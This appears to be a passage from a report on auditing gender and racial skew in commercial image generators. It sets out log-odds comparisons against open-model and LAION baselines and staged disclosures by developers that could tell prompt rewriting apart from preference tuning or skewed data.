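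For the pattern test, the team could get baselines by running the same 24 prompts on Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, and by counting men and women in LAION-400M pictures with similar captions. Girrbach and colleagues provide their gender labels for these pictures on request. For each job, the team would then plot the log-odds that the commercial model shows a woman against the log-odds in each baseline, adding 0.5 to the counts of men and women to avoid dividing by zero. A slope near 1 with a constant gap suggests a uniform push or data with more women throughout. A slope near 0 suggests rewriting, and a slope well above 1 suggests preference tuning or strong guidance.

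Google's current model might again draw 95% women for "a person". If it also draws 90% female surgeons and no male nurses, and nearly everyone is white, fixed-ratio rewriting and broad diversity tuning are unlikely explanations. A correction for gender alone, preference tuning and unusual web data would all remain possible. If instead a fifth of the nurses are men and race varies widely, a diversity instruction becomes the most likely explanation, and any rewritten prompts in the log could confirm it.

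The audit alone could not establish over-correction, because it would measure only the final share of women. It would not show the share before tuning, the developer's target, the gender balance of the training data or the pictures that the product withheld. Google or OpenAI could supply most of this information by running the four neutral phrases and the 24 jobs on the model after pretraining, after preference tuning, after any diversity tuning and with the prompt rewriter switched on. They could publish the share of women at each stage, along with the target, without revealing any training pictures or model weights.
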